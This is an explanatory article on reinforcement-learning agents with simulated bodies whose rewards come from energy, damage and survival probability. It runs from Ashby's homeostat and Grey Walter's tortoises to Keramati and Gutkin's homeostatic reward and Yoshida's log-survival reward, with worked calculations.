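# Reinforcement-learning agents whose rewards come from eating, damage and survival

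## What it means to give a learning agent a body

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Usually a designer decides in advance which events are rewarded or penalised, such as winning a game or hitting a wall. Researchers in robotics, computational neuroscience and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in machines and simulations) have also built agents with a body, often a simulated one, that has a store of energy, a temperature or a level of health. What such an agent eats or touches changes its body, and the reward can depend on that change. The same piece of food may then bring a large reward to a starving agent and a negative one to an agent that has just eaten.

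A simple example is an agent that lives on a grid of nine squares. At each time step, it can move up, down, left or right, or eat whatever is on its square. Its energy falls a little at every step, and it dies when its energy reaches zero. The grid contains two kinds of object, A and B. One restores energy and the other does damage, but the agent's program doesn't specify which is which, so the agent can learn the difference only by eating them. The same is true in the very similar world of *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016).

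### The learning problem

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the agent stands, where A and B lie, and how much energy remains. An *action* is one of the five things the agent can do. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually a set of probabilities, such as "eat with probability 0.9, step left with probability 0.1". An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end, which for this agent means one life. Often the agent cannot access the full state and must act on an *observation*, a partial or imprecise reading of it.

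The agent's task is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the long run. A common way to add up the long run is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps after the next one counts for about 60 per cent of its face value and a reward fifty steps after it for about 8 per cent. The *value* of a state is the sum that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the same expectation for an agent that takes that action first.

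Learning consists largely in correcting estimates of these values. One standard rule, Sarsa, changes the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and α (alpha) is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. If the agent has never eaten B, all its estimates are 0, and eating B brings a reward of −10, then with α at 0.1 the estimate for eating B drops to −1. A second bite takes it to −1.9 if nothing else has changed. After that, the estimate for stepping onto B's square also falls when the agent follows the step with a bite, because the update for the step includes the estimate for the bite. The agent can therefore learn to avoid approaching B as well as eating it.

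None of this happens unless the agent sometimes tries actions that look poor or that it has not tested, so most algorithms mix in a small share of random moves. Such a move can kill an agent with a body, but in simulation the next episode begins with a new body and the estimates the agent has already learned. Its *learned caution*, the avoidance of things that have harmed it, may therefore rest on the experience of many deaths, unlike that of any animal.

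Reinforcement-learning theory covers how to maximise reward in depth, but offers very little on what should count as reward. This gap hardly matters for a game, but for a living thing, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) write in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the major question is which resources are good for the organism and worth foraging for, and which are harmful. In the standard set-up, the model's designer answers this question before learning starts.

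### The body

The *internal state* is the set of variables that describe the body. In the simplest case this is energy alone, but it can also be energy, water, temperature and health together. Each variable can have a *setpoint*, its ideal value. The *viability zone* is the range of internal states around the setpoint in which the agent stays alive. If energy is the only variable, the zone is an interval, such as 0 to 100. With energy and water, it is a region of a plane, and an agent with ideal energy can still leave it by running short of water.

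For a body that runs on energy, most simulations use some version of one piece of bookkeeping:

new energy = old energy + intake − metabolism − cost of movement − damage

Suppose the setpoint is 60, and the agent uses 1 unit per step for metabolism and 1 more when it moves. Object A supplies 10 units, and object B does 15 units of damage. An agent that starts hungry, at 40, might go through these six steps.

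| Step | Action | Change in energy | Energy | Distance from setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | moves | −1 −1 | 38 | 22 |
| 2 | moves | −1 −1 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | eats A | +10 −1 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | moves | −1 −1 | 43 | 17 |
| 5 | eats B | −1 −15 | 27 | 33 |
| 6 | moves | −1 −1 | 25 | 35 |

From here, an agent that keeps moving and finds no more food dies 13 steps later, while one that stands still lasts until the 25th step. Searching for food uses up food, so a good policy has to balance the food the agent might find against the food it uses while searching.

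Yoshida and colleagues write the same update for any number of variables as H(t+1) = H(t) + K(t), where H is the internal state and K is an event's total effect on it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of internal regulation in artificial agents, uses a more general form, v(t+1) = f(v(t), a(t), s(t)) + ε(t), in which the next internal state can be any function of the current one, the action and the outside world, plus a random term. This form can represent a sick body that digests less of its food than a healthy one.

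Real bodies also have less sharply defined ideal values and viability zones. Candia-Rivera gives each variable a preferred range instead of a single ideal value, with penalties that may differ above and below the range. Yoshida replaces the sharp edge of the viability zone with a chance of survival that varies with the internal state.

*Interoception* is an agent's sensing of its own internal state. In a program, this can be as simple as adding an energy reading to the inputs that describe the grid. Candia-Rivera counts a reading as interoceptive only if it helps steer behaviour and learning, so a battery reading that the agent never uses is passive telemetry.

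In Yoshida's scheme, the agent consists of a learner and a body. The learner interacts with the world only through the body, which passes on sensations and carries out commands. The energy store is therefore part of the learner's environment, something it has to discover and manage. Ashby (1952) had made the same observation about people in *Design for a Brain*. A child has to learn to chew bread without biting its own tongue, and both bread and tongue are part of the environment for the child's cerebral cortex.

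### Choices that the experimenter makes

Two simulated bodies with the same energy equation can pose very different learning problems, depending largely on whether harm kills. If eating B only drains energy, the agent can try it several times and recover. If B is lethal, one bite ends the episode, and the agent has to learn from the loss of the rewards that would have followed. Experimenters need to take particular care when all the rewards are penalties, because death ends the penalties too and the agent can learn to prefer it.

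Timing matters as much. If a poison acts at once, the agent can easily link the damage to what it ate. If the damage arrives fifty steps after the meal, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces its weight at the moment of eating to about 8 per cent, and the agent has meanwhile taken dozens of other actions that could seem to be the cause. The difficulty also depends on what the poisonous object looks like. When A and B have different colours, the agent needs to learn one fact about each colour. When a poisonous object resembles a nourishing one, the agent faces a harder *perceptual choice*. It has to decide whether to eat, approach or avoid an object from how it looks or what class it seems to belong to, and it will sometimes be wrong.

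Finally, the experimenter decides whether the agent senses its own state. Without interoception, an agent with 10 units of energy and an agent with 90 receive the same observation when the objects lie on the same squares. Unless the agent can infer its hunger from memory, its policy must treat the two situations alike. If the reward for a meal depends on hunger, it will then seem to vary at random.

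### Four ways to link the body to learning

So far the body changes when the agent eats, but that change does not yet affect learning. A designer could still give +1 for every A and −1 for every B and ignore the energy level. This is *externally specified reward*, which is attached to an object or event regardless of the agent's internal state. Yoshida objected that almost all earlier studies of survival relied on hand-made rewards that do not guarantee survival, and expected this weakness to matter most in complex tasks where an agent must learn for days or months. Researchers have tried four alternatives.

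The best-known approach computes reward from the *drive*, a number that measures how far the internal state is from its setpoint. The *homeostatic reward* for an event equals the fall in drive that it causes. If the distance in the table above is used as the drive, the meal at step 3 earns +9 and the meal at step 5 earns −16.

*Survival reward* starts from the probability that the agent survives the next time step, rather than from an ideal value to aim for. An internal variable matters only to the extent that it affects that probability.

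The body can also affect the learner directly. An object might slow the agent's learning, dull its senses or make its actions more random, damaging the abilities the agent needs to learn to avoid that object. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines a similar idea, *vulnerability*, as the body's state affecting the agent's ability to regulate that state, so the agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition worsens.

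In the remaining arrangement, *evolved reward*, selection determines the reward function. In the simulations in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations, and agents that keep up their energy live longer and leave more offspring.

In all four cases the designer no longer assigns a value to each object but still specifies the body, so the reward still depends on the designer's choices. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* comes close to treating the reward as the agent's own when it describes homeostatic parameters as fundamental to the agent's viability and therefore not arbitrary. That claim is plausible for an animal, because a long history of selection shaped its body temperature. In a simulation, somebody chose the 60 and the 15 units of damage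 that B does. The main question about agents of this kind is how much difference it makes that the designer specifies the body instead of the value of each object.

### Early machines, from the homeostat to the Cyber Rodents

Machines that act to keep themselves within bounds are older than reinforcement learning. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, began by asking what survival means in measurable terms. A man is unharmed if his hair is cut from four inches to one, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called quantities such as blood pressure essential variables, and defined survival as behaviour that keeps them all within their limits, a range now called the viability zone. His standard example of learning was a kitten near a fire. At first the kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or stalk them, but later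 it settles where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little.

Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 to show that a mechanism could adapt in this way. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and these currents moved the other magnets. The strength and direction of the connections determined whether the magnets settled or kept swinging further out. Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, so the whole machine had 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch stepped through its settings until one brought the magnet back. In a trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three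 settings failed before the fourth worked. The homeostat could change its own behaviour whenever an internal variable left the permitted range, without any information about the cause. It was not a learner in the modern sense, because it kept no record of the failures and added up no rewards.

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built the idea into wheeled robots. His robot tortoises of 1949, Elmer and Elsie, each had a photoelectric cell, two vacuum tubes and two motors. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reconstructs how they worked. In the dark, the steering turned continuously and the tortoise wandered in loops. Moderate light stopped the steering and sent the tortoise forward, while very bright light started the steering again, so it veered off before reaching the lamp. The recharging hutch was brightly lit, and the brightness that repelled a tortoise depended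 on the charge left in its batteries. A tortoise with full batteries therefore turned away at the door, while one with failing batteries went in. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes the machines dancing near the hutch until their charge ran low. A tortoise's internal state thus determined whether it avoided or approached the hutch, but it received no reward and this model could not learn from experience.

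The evidence for these performances is mixed. A time-exposure photograph shows Elsie finding and entering the hutch, but the straight run home in the newsreel film was almost certainly staged. Holland concludes that someone had disabled the steering.

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda approached the question through decision theory. In a 1962 paper he introduced the fungus-eater, an imaginary robot that mines uranium on a distant planet and lives on wild fungi. *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* (Toda and Miyamae, 1967) analyses a version in which the robot's only goal is to collect as much uranium as possible. Each unit of travel burns one unit of the food in its stomach, and it dies when its stomach is empty. On each one-unit stretch of road, there is a probability *p* that a fungus and a lump of ore appear together on different paths, so that the robot can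 take only one. Each fungus fuels *a* units of travel, so a robot that always picks the fungus gains *p* × *a* units of food per stretch on average and burns one. If *p* × *a* is less than 1, the fungi cannot sustain the robot indefinitely, and the best policy is to take the ore every time, even though the robot will starve. If *p* × *a* is greater than 1 and the robot has a fixed lifespan, the best policy is to eat until its stomach holds about enough for the rest of its life, and to mine from then on.

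Toda and Miyamae insist that the fungus-eater values food only as a means to ore, although during its eating phase it would look devoted to its own survival. *Self-preservation*, meaning behaviour that keeps an agent alive or intact, can come from a goal that does not include survival, and an observer who sees only the eating cannot tell whether survival is the goal. Pfeifer (1994) later used physical robots named after the fungus-eater, the "New Fungus Eaters", to illustrate a new approach to the study of emotion.

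The Cyber Rodents, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described in 2005, were robots that combined a body, learning and inheritance. Each was 22 centimetres long and had a camera, infrared sensors, two wheels and a magnetic jaw for latching onto battery packs to recharge. It could also copy its "genes" to another robot by infrared signal. In an experiment that Doya reports, a robot began by sending random commands to its wheels, received a reward whenever it caught a battery pack, and learned to drive straight at the nearest one. The genes held settings for the learning process, such as the speed of memory update and the breadth of random exploration. Selection in simulation favoured the individuals that caught the most packs, and the resulting settings then helped the physical robots to learn. The robots ran on real batteries and would stop without charge, but Doya describes the reward as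 coming from catching a pack and doesn't mention how much charge the robot lacked.

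## Reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that bodily needs produce a drive, and that an outcome rewards an animal by reducing that drive. His drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics pointed to behaviour it could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they are short of food or water, and they work for things that relieve no need directly, such as a light that predicts food.

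Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin put the idea in mathematical form and combined it with reinforcement learning, first in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and at greater length in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In their theory, the reward comes from the change in the body, and the agent learns from it with a standard rule such as Sarsa. This explains why the light gains value. Food follows it, just as a square on the grid gains value from what the agent eats there.

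### The drive function

With the internal variables written as h₁, h₂ and so on, and their setpoints as h₁*, h₂* and so on, Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

To compute the drive, the modeller raises each variable's deviation from its setpoint to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. The modeller chooses m and n. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from the setpoint. When both are 1, it is the sum of the deviations, known as city-block distance, although the published 2014 paper calls this case Euclidean.

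The homeostatic reward for an event that changes the internal state from H to H + K is then

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only variable, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square root of the deficit to the fourth power, which is the deficit squared. The table shows the reward for the same food and the same poison at different levels of hunger.

| Event | Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
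|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eats food worth 2 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 9 | +16 |
| eats food worth 2 | 1 | −1 (a surplus) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| eats poison costing 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 25 | −21 |
| eats poison costing 3 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 64 | −39 |

The food gives a hungry agent a large reward but gives a nearly full agent none, because the meal takes the nearly full agent as far above the setpoint as it was below it. The penalty for eating the poison is almost twice as large for the weaker agent.

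Some earlier models also made reward depend on hunger, by multiplying a fixed reward by the level of deprivation. The two approaches give nearly the same rewards for small meals but different ones for large meals. At a deficit of 5, a meal of 12 units leaves a surplus of 7, so its homeostatic reward is 25 − 49, or −24. Under the multiplying rule, the same meal would be six times as rewarding as a meal of 2. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing this difference experimentally. If their theory is right, the value of a meal to a slightly hungry animal should rise and then fall as the meal gets larger, whereas under the multiplying rule it should keep rising in a straight line.

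In animals, digestion takes hours, but the reward signal in the brain arrives at once. The theory therefore treats taste as an estimate of what the food will do to the body.

### Why collecting reward keeps the body near its setpoint

The central result of the theory takes only a few lines of algebra. Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drives after each later step D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, then D₂ − D₃, and an agent with discount factor γ adds them up as

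(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as a loss and then, one step later and slightly discounted, as a gain. D₁, for instance, enters as −D₁ + γD₁, which is −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. The policy that earns the most discounted reward therefore also minimizes the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective. The derivation does not depend on m or n, or on what the agent eats.

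For example, two agents might both start with a deficit of 2, and so a drive of 4. One eats at once and stays at the setpoint, so its rewards are 4, 0 and 0. The other lets its deficit grow to 4, brings it back to 2 and then reaches the setpoint, so its rewards are −12, +12 and +4. With γ = 0.9, the second agent's total is −12 + 10.8 + 3.24 = 2.04, about half the first agent's 4. The formula gives the same total, 4 − 0.1 × (16 + 0.9 × 4) = 2.04.

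Without discounting (γ = 1), both agents score 4 because every drive between the start and the end cancels out, leaving the first drive minus the last. An agent that nearly starves on the way to the setpoint then scores the same as one that goes straight there. Discounting breaks the tie because it gives the agent a reason to collect relief early and put off harm. Keramati and Gutkin predict from this that an animal offered one helpful and one harmful outcome, which together leave its body where it started, should take the helpful one first.

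They also draw a more general conclusion, that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable. This would give a biological purpose to a habit that can look like impatience. But the conclusion depends on their definition of reward, since only an agent rewarded for changes in drive has to discount. If the reward at each step were instead the negative of the current drive, the first agent above would lose nothing and the second would lose 16 + 4 = 20, with no discounting at all.

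On a one-hour walk across hills between two fixed points, the climbs minus the descents come to the same total on any route, but the sum of the heights depends on the route. Keramati and Gutkin use such a walk as an illustration, with height standing for drive, and wrongly claim that if the walker weights all moments equally, the sum of the heights depends only on where the walk starts and ends. They also extend their results to every form of discounting, including the hyperbolic form, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. However, the exact equivalence holds only for the usual discounting by a constant factor. Under other forms, reward-seeking still penalises later drives but weights them differently from the rewards.

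The proof in the 2014 paper covers paths that end at the setpoint, where the drive is zero, so death needs separate treatment. If an episode ends after T steps at some other drive, D_T, the algebra leaves an extra penalty of γ^(T−1) × D_T, equal to what the agent would have lost by staying at that drive forever. An agent that dies at a deficit of 8 therefore scores better than one that reaches a deficit of 10 at the same moment and lives on there. The theorem links reward to closeness to the setpoint, which protects life only if the designer has made the drive high enough at every edge of the viability zone.

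### A small change that removes the incentive

A designer might think it tidier to discount the second drive in the reward formula, since it lies one step in the future. The reward would then be D₀ − γD₁ on the first step, D₁ − γD₂ on the second, and so on. Added up with discounting, these rewards become

(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + …

Now each later drive cancels completely. If the run continues indefinitely and the drive stays bounded, the total is D₀ whatever the agent does, so an agent that feeds itself earns the same as one that sits still and starves.

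This is an instance of a general theorem about *reward shaping*, which means giving a learner extra rewards as hints. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number, called its *potential*, and may add γ times the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Any other addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. If the potential is the drive with a minus sign, the permitted addition is exactly D₀ − γD₁. Adding this to another reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but if it is the only reward, the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

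Homeostatic reward escapes this fate by a narrow margin. It splits into two parts:

D₀ − D₁ = (D₀ − γD₁) − (1 − γ)D₁

The first part is pure shaping, so only the second part, a penalty of (1 − γ) times the new drive, affects which policy is best. When γ is 0.95, the penalty at each step is 5 per cent of the new drive.

The shaping part still affects learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. A homeostatic agent whose estimates all start at zero therefore learns like an agent that receives only the 5 per cent penalty but starts by valuing each state at minus its drive. Those starting estimates are exactly right for an agent whose condition never changes, because a penalty of 5 per cent of the drive at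 every step, discounted at 0.95, adds up to the whole drive. In effect, the designer tells the agent in advance how bad each bodily condition is, and the agent has to learn which actions lead to it.

### Curvature and risk

The squared drive also makes an agent averse to risk. At a deficit of 5, a sure gain of 1 unit of food lowers the drive from 25 to 16, a reward of 9. An even chance of gaining 2 units or nothing supplies the same amount of food on average, but the reward is 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 8. The first unit is worth 9 and the second only 7, so the chance of gaining the second does not make up for the equal chance of missing the first. If the drive were the deficit itself rather than its square, every unit would be worth 1 and the agent would have no preference.

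The agent also prefers certainty when it faces losses. At a deficit of 5, a sure loss of 1 gives a reward of −11, while an even chance of losing 2 or nothing gives −12 on average. A loss of 1 also outweighs a gain of 1, which Yoshida and colleagues compare with the loss aversion that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in people. But Kahneman and Tversky found that people's attitude to risk differs between gains and losses, and Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their drive function does not reproduce this difference.

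The agent is risk-averse only if the drive rises faster than the deficit, which requires n to be larger than m. The full condition in the 2014 paper is n > m > 1, and requiring m > 1 makes one pressing need reduce the reward for satisfying another. The 2011 paper reverses m and n, which under its own formula would produce an agent that prefers gambles. For example, if the drive were the square root of the deficit, the reward would be about 0.24 for the sure gain above and about 0.25 for the gamble.

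The modeller thus sets the agent's attitude to risk, by choosing the exponents m and n, before the agent has learned anything. The agent then learns from experience which option is risky. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets m, n and the setpoints in animals, which would make the attitude to risk a product of selection, but they chose the values themselves in their simulations.

One of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations tests risk aversion with a standard laboratory task, in which an animal shows its preference by where it spends its time. The simulated agent can stay in its compartment or cross to the other one. The safe compartment provides 2 units of energy on every trial. The risky one provides 8 units with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise nothing, which also averages 2. The agent starts at its setpoint and uses 2 units per trial, as much as it receives on average. It learns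 to prefer the safe compartment.

The result fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of curvature than it seems, because any drive that is lowest at the setpoint, including a plain uncurved distance, would favour the safe side here. An agent that starts at the setpoint remains there if it stays on the safe side, while one trial on the risky side takes it either 2 units below or 6 units above, an average distance of 3. The gamble at a deficit of 5 isolates the effect of curvature because neither option takes the agent past the setpoint.

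Because of the curvature, an agent that cannot tell whether an object is food or poison should accept more doubtful objects when it is hungrier. If an object has a 75 per cent chance of being the food in the table and is otherwise the poison, an agent with a deficit of 5 gains 2.25 on average by eating it, counting only the immediate reward. An agent with a deficit of 2 loses 2.25 on average, since it would gain only 4 from the food but lose 21 from the poison. Hunger increases both the gain from food and the loss from poison, but it increases the gain by a larger factor. Preferring a certain option can also be a mistake if that option is too small to keep the agent alive.

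### Dangerous states that the agent has never visited

Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agents would learn to avoid lethal extremes, such as a body temperature above 45°C, without ever reaching them. This matters because learning by trial and error appears to require visiting a bad state to learn that it is bad, which an animal cannot do when the state is lethal.

In one simulation, the internal state is a single number with a setpoint of 0, and on each trial the agent raises or lowers it by 1. The agent starts at 30 with no information about either action. At first it moves at random, so the chance of ten steps in a row away from the setpoint is only 1 in 1,024. Each step away from the setpoint increases the drive and gives the agent a negative reward, which makes it less likely to take that step again when it returns to the same state. Over many repetitions, the agent drifts towards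 the setpoint.

One agent that ran for a million trials never went further than 40 units from the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin then ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 trials each. The agents' average state converged on the setpoint, and the largest deviation was 61 units. Learning kept the agents closer to the setpoint than random steps would have. After 1,500 random steps, their positions would have a standard deviation of about 39 units, and the most extreme of the 100,000 agents would get roughly 200 units from the setpoint.

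The limit is probabilistic, though. An agent has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of taking the 31 outward steps in a row needed to get from 30 to 61 without turning back. The agent that reached 61 had therefore almost certainly turned back on the way and then repeated outward steps that had already brought it a negative reward. It would have died if the edge of its viability zone had been at 60.

Keramati and Gutkin repeated the simulation with different starting points, exponents, exploration rates and discount factors, and report that the agents stayed within bounds each time, even with no discounting. The equivalence theorem cannot explain the case with no discounting, because an outward step and an inward step are then eventually worth the same. The more likely explanation is how the agents learn. The penalty for an outward step comes at once, while the reward for undoing it comes later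 and takes time to affect the agent's estimate of that step.

This explains how agents avoid lethal states that none of them has tried, but only when the danger builds gradually. In the simulation, every step is small and reversible and the drive rises smoothly, so the agent receives many mild warnings before it comes near an extreme. Cold, thirst and hunger often build this way, but a poison that kills in one bite does not. If an agent with a deficit of 2 eats something that raises the deficit by 100, it goes from safety to death in a single step, with no intermediate states to learn from. The same is true of a fall from a cliff, because the state of the body is normal until the agent hits the ground.

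The agent also cannot die in the simulation, so it can always return from a deviation as large as 61. It never has to work out that extreme states are bad, because the drive function rises towards them and so penalises each step in that direction. The agent learns caution from its own experience of small harms, but that experience can guide it only because the designer made drive increase towards the dangerous states.

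### Acting before the deficit appears

Hull's critics had argued that drive reduction could not explain why animals prepare for a need, since preparing often takes the body away from its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin answer with an experiment on alcohol, which lowers body temperature, that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. The experimenters injected animals with alcohol every day, always after the same distinctive signal, and measured their temperature over the next two hours. The animals' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up at the signal, before the cooling began.

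In the simulated version, an agent notices the signal and either starts a warming response or does nothing. The alcohol follows an hour later in either case. The warming response partly offsets the cooling caused by the alcohol, which keeps the temperature closer to its setpoint. On average across 500 simulated agents, the warming response became steadily more common and the drop in temperature faded. When Keramati and Gutkin then left out the alcohol, the agents overheated, as the animals had.

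The 2011 paper works out how much preparation is best in a simpler case. An animal is at its ideal temperature when a cue signals a cold spell that will lower its temperature by 4 units for one step. If the animal does nothing, its squared drive is 0 and then 16. If it first warms itself by 2 units, its squared drive is 4 at both steps, which halves the total. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the best amount of warming is half the coming drop, as long as the discount factor is very close to 1 but not equal to 1. At exactly 1, every amount of warming scores zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

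This example also requires a curved drive. If the drive were the plain distance, doing nothing would give 0 and then 4, and warming by 2 would give 2 and then 2. The totals are equal, so discounting would favour waiting, because later deviations count less.

These results answer the old objection, because an agent that maximises the long-run sum of drive reductions will accept a temporary increase in drive if this prevents a larger one. Yoshida and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature to help clear an infection and return the immune system to its usual state. In the simulation of the alcohol experiment, however, the agent had only two options, and one was a ready-made countermeasure of suitable strength. The agent learned when to use the countermeasure but did not have to discover it.

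### Bodies that change continuously

In most of these simulations, time passes in equal steps and the body often stays as it is until the agent acts. An agent in such a body could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing for ever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, rebuilt the theory for a body that drifts all the time. Reward becomes the speed at which the drive is falling at each moment, and the long-run value of a policy becomes

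V = D + ln(γ) × J

where D is the current drive and J is the discounted total of all future drive, added up continuously. Because γ is below 1, its logarithm ln(γ) is negative, so the policy with the highest V is again the one with the lowest J. The formula has the same structure as the one for separate steps, with ln(γ) in place of −(1 − γ). For γ at 0.95, the two numbers are −0.051 and −0.05.

Laurencon and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that moves around a flat, enclosed area where each resource has a fixed location. The agent can walk, run, turn, consume a resource or sleep. As muscle fatigue builds up, the agent loses the ability to run and then to walk, and beyond a certain lack of sleep it can only sleep. The agent starts with its drive function but without a model of how its body or surroundings work. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's state will change,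 and another learns to estimate J. The agent usually picks the action that the two networks together rate best, but sometimes it picks one at random.

After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped the agent's estimates of J across the area. When the agent lacked a particular resource, the estimates were lowest near that resource, so it had learned where to go for what it needed. They present the work as a proof of concept, and they left out standard techniques that would have made learning more efficient. They also say their agents avoid risk, but they use the Euclidean drive, which for a single need is just the deficit and has no curvature. As the worked gamble above shows, such an agent is indifferent to risk when it has only one need and the outcomes stay below the setpoint.

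*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, a follow-up by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), describes in more detail what happens to the body during learning. The simulation used two resources with setpoints of 1 and 2, and was run for 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000 iterations. The agent began with very little of either resource. While it explored, both levels fell below zero and its fatigue rose quickly. The levels later recovered, and in the longer runs both settled near their setpoints. The agent wandered widely at first, then moved mostly back and forth between the two resources. About 30 per cent of its actions were exploratory.

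The agent learned to maintain a body that constantly runs down, which the original simulations had barely tested. The early part of the runs is harder to interpret as survival, because a body cannot contain a negative amount of food and an animal whose reserves ran out would be dead. The simulated agent continued through this period and used what it learned to recover. The resources never moved or ran out, and no other agents or chance events disturbed the environment. Neither the 2021 nor the 2024 experiment included a matching agent with externally specified reward, so the experiments show that homeostatic reward can produce this behaviour but not that the behaviour requires it.

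## Reward as the chance of staying alive

Homeostatic reward keeps an agent near its setpoint, which protects its life only if the drive is high enough at every edge of the viability zone. In Yoshida's formulation, the agent's goal is instead to be alive at every step up to some horizon T, and its internal state matters only because it changes the chance of being alive at the next step.

### From survival to reward

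Each state has a survival probability p, the chance that an agent in that state is still alive one step later. Yoshida requires p to be above zero everywhere, so no state means certain death. If a run takes the agent through states with survival probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its chance of surviving the whole run is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Both the world and the policy involve chance, so one policy can produce many different runs. The goal is therefore to maximise the average of this product over all the runs.

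Reinforcement learning adds rewards and cannot multiply them. For a single run, taking logarithms would solve this by turning the product of rewards into a sum. With many runs, however, the target is the logarithm of an average, which doesn't split into separate contributions from each step.

Yoshida gets around this with a variational lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the logarithm of the survival probability and is easier to raise. The method uses a second policy to approximate how agents that survive under the current policy behave. The gap between the bound and the logarithm measures how far the second policy's runs differ from the survivors' runs, which are the current policy's possible runs weighted by the chance of surviving them. One step adjusts the second policy to raise the bound, which brings its runs closer to the survivors' runs, and the next step copies that policy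 into the agent. If each step is carried out exactly, the bound never falls.

After the copying, the two policies are the same and the bound reduces to the average over runs of log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T. This is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning with the reward

r = log p

An agent with no model of its environment can therefore skip the two-step procedure and maximise this reward with a standard method such as Sarsa.

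The bound averages the logarithms of the survival chances instead of taking the logarithm of their average, which gives bad runs too much weight. Suppose one policy gives a 50 per cent chance of survival in every run, while another gives 90 per cent in half its runs and 20 per cent in the rest. The second policy is better, since its agents survive 55 per cent of the time. But its average logarithm is −0.86, against −0.69 for the first, so the survival reward favours the first. A high bound guarantees a high chance of survival, but the policy with the highest bound may not give the highest chance of survival.

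### The two-object experiment

Yoshida tested the reward on a grid of three squares by three. The agent's battery runs from 0 to 100 and loses 1 unit per step. Eating object A adds 5 units. Eating object B leaves the battery alone but halves the agent's chance of surviving that step. With E for the battery level, the survival probability is

p = exp(−(E − 60)² / 1000), halved if the agent has just eaten B

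and the reward is its logarithm.

| Battery | Chance of surviving the step | Reward | Reward after eating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 50 or 70 | 90% | −0.10 | −0.79 |
| 34 | 51% | −0.68 | −1.37 |
| 20 or 100 | 20% | −1.60 | −2.29 |
| 0 | 3% | −3.60 | −4.29 |

One bite of poison carries a penalty of 0.69, about the same as one step at a battery level of 34. The agent never gets a positive reward for eating, but a meal at level 40 leaves it at 44 instead of 39, which reduces its next penalty from 0.44 to 0.26.

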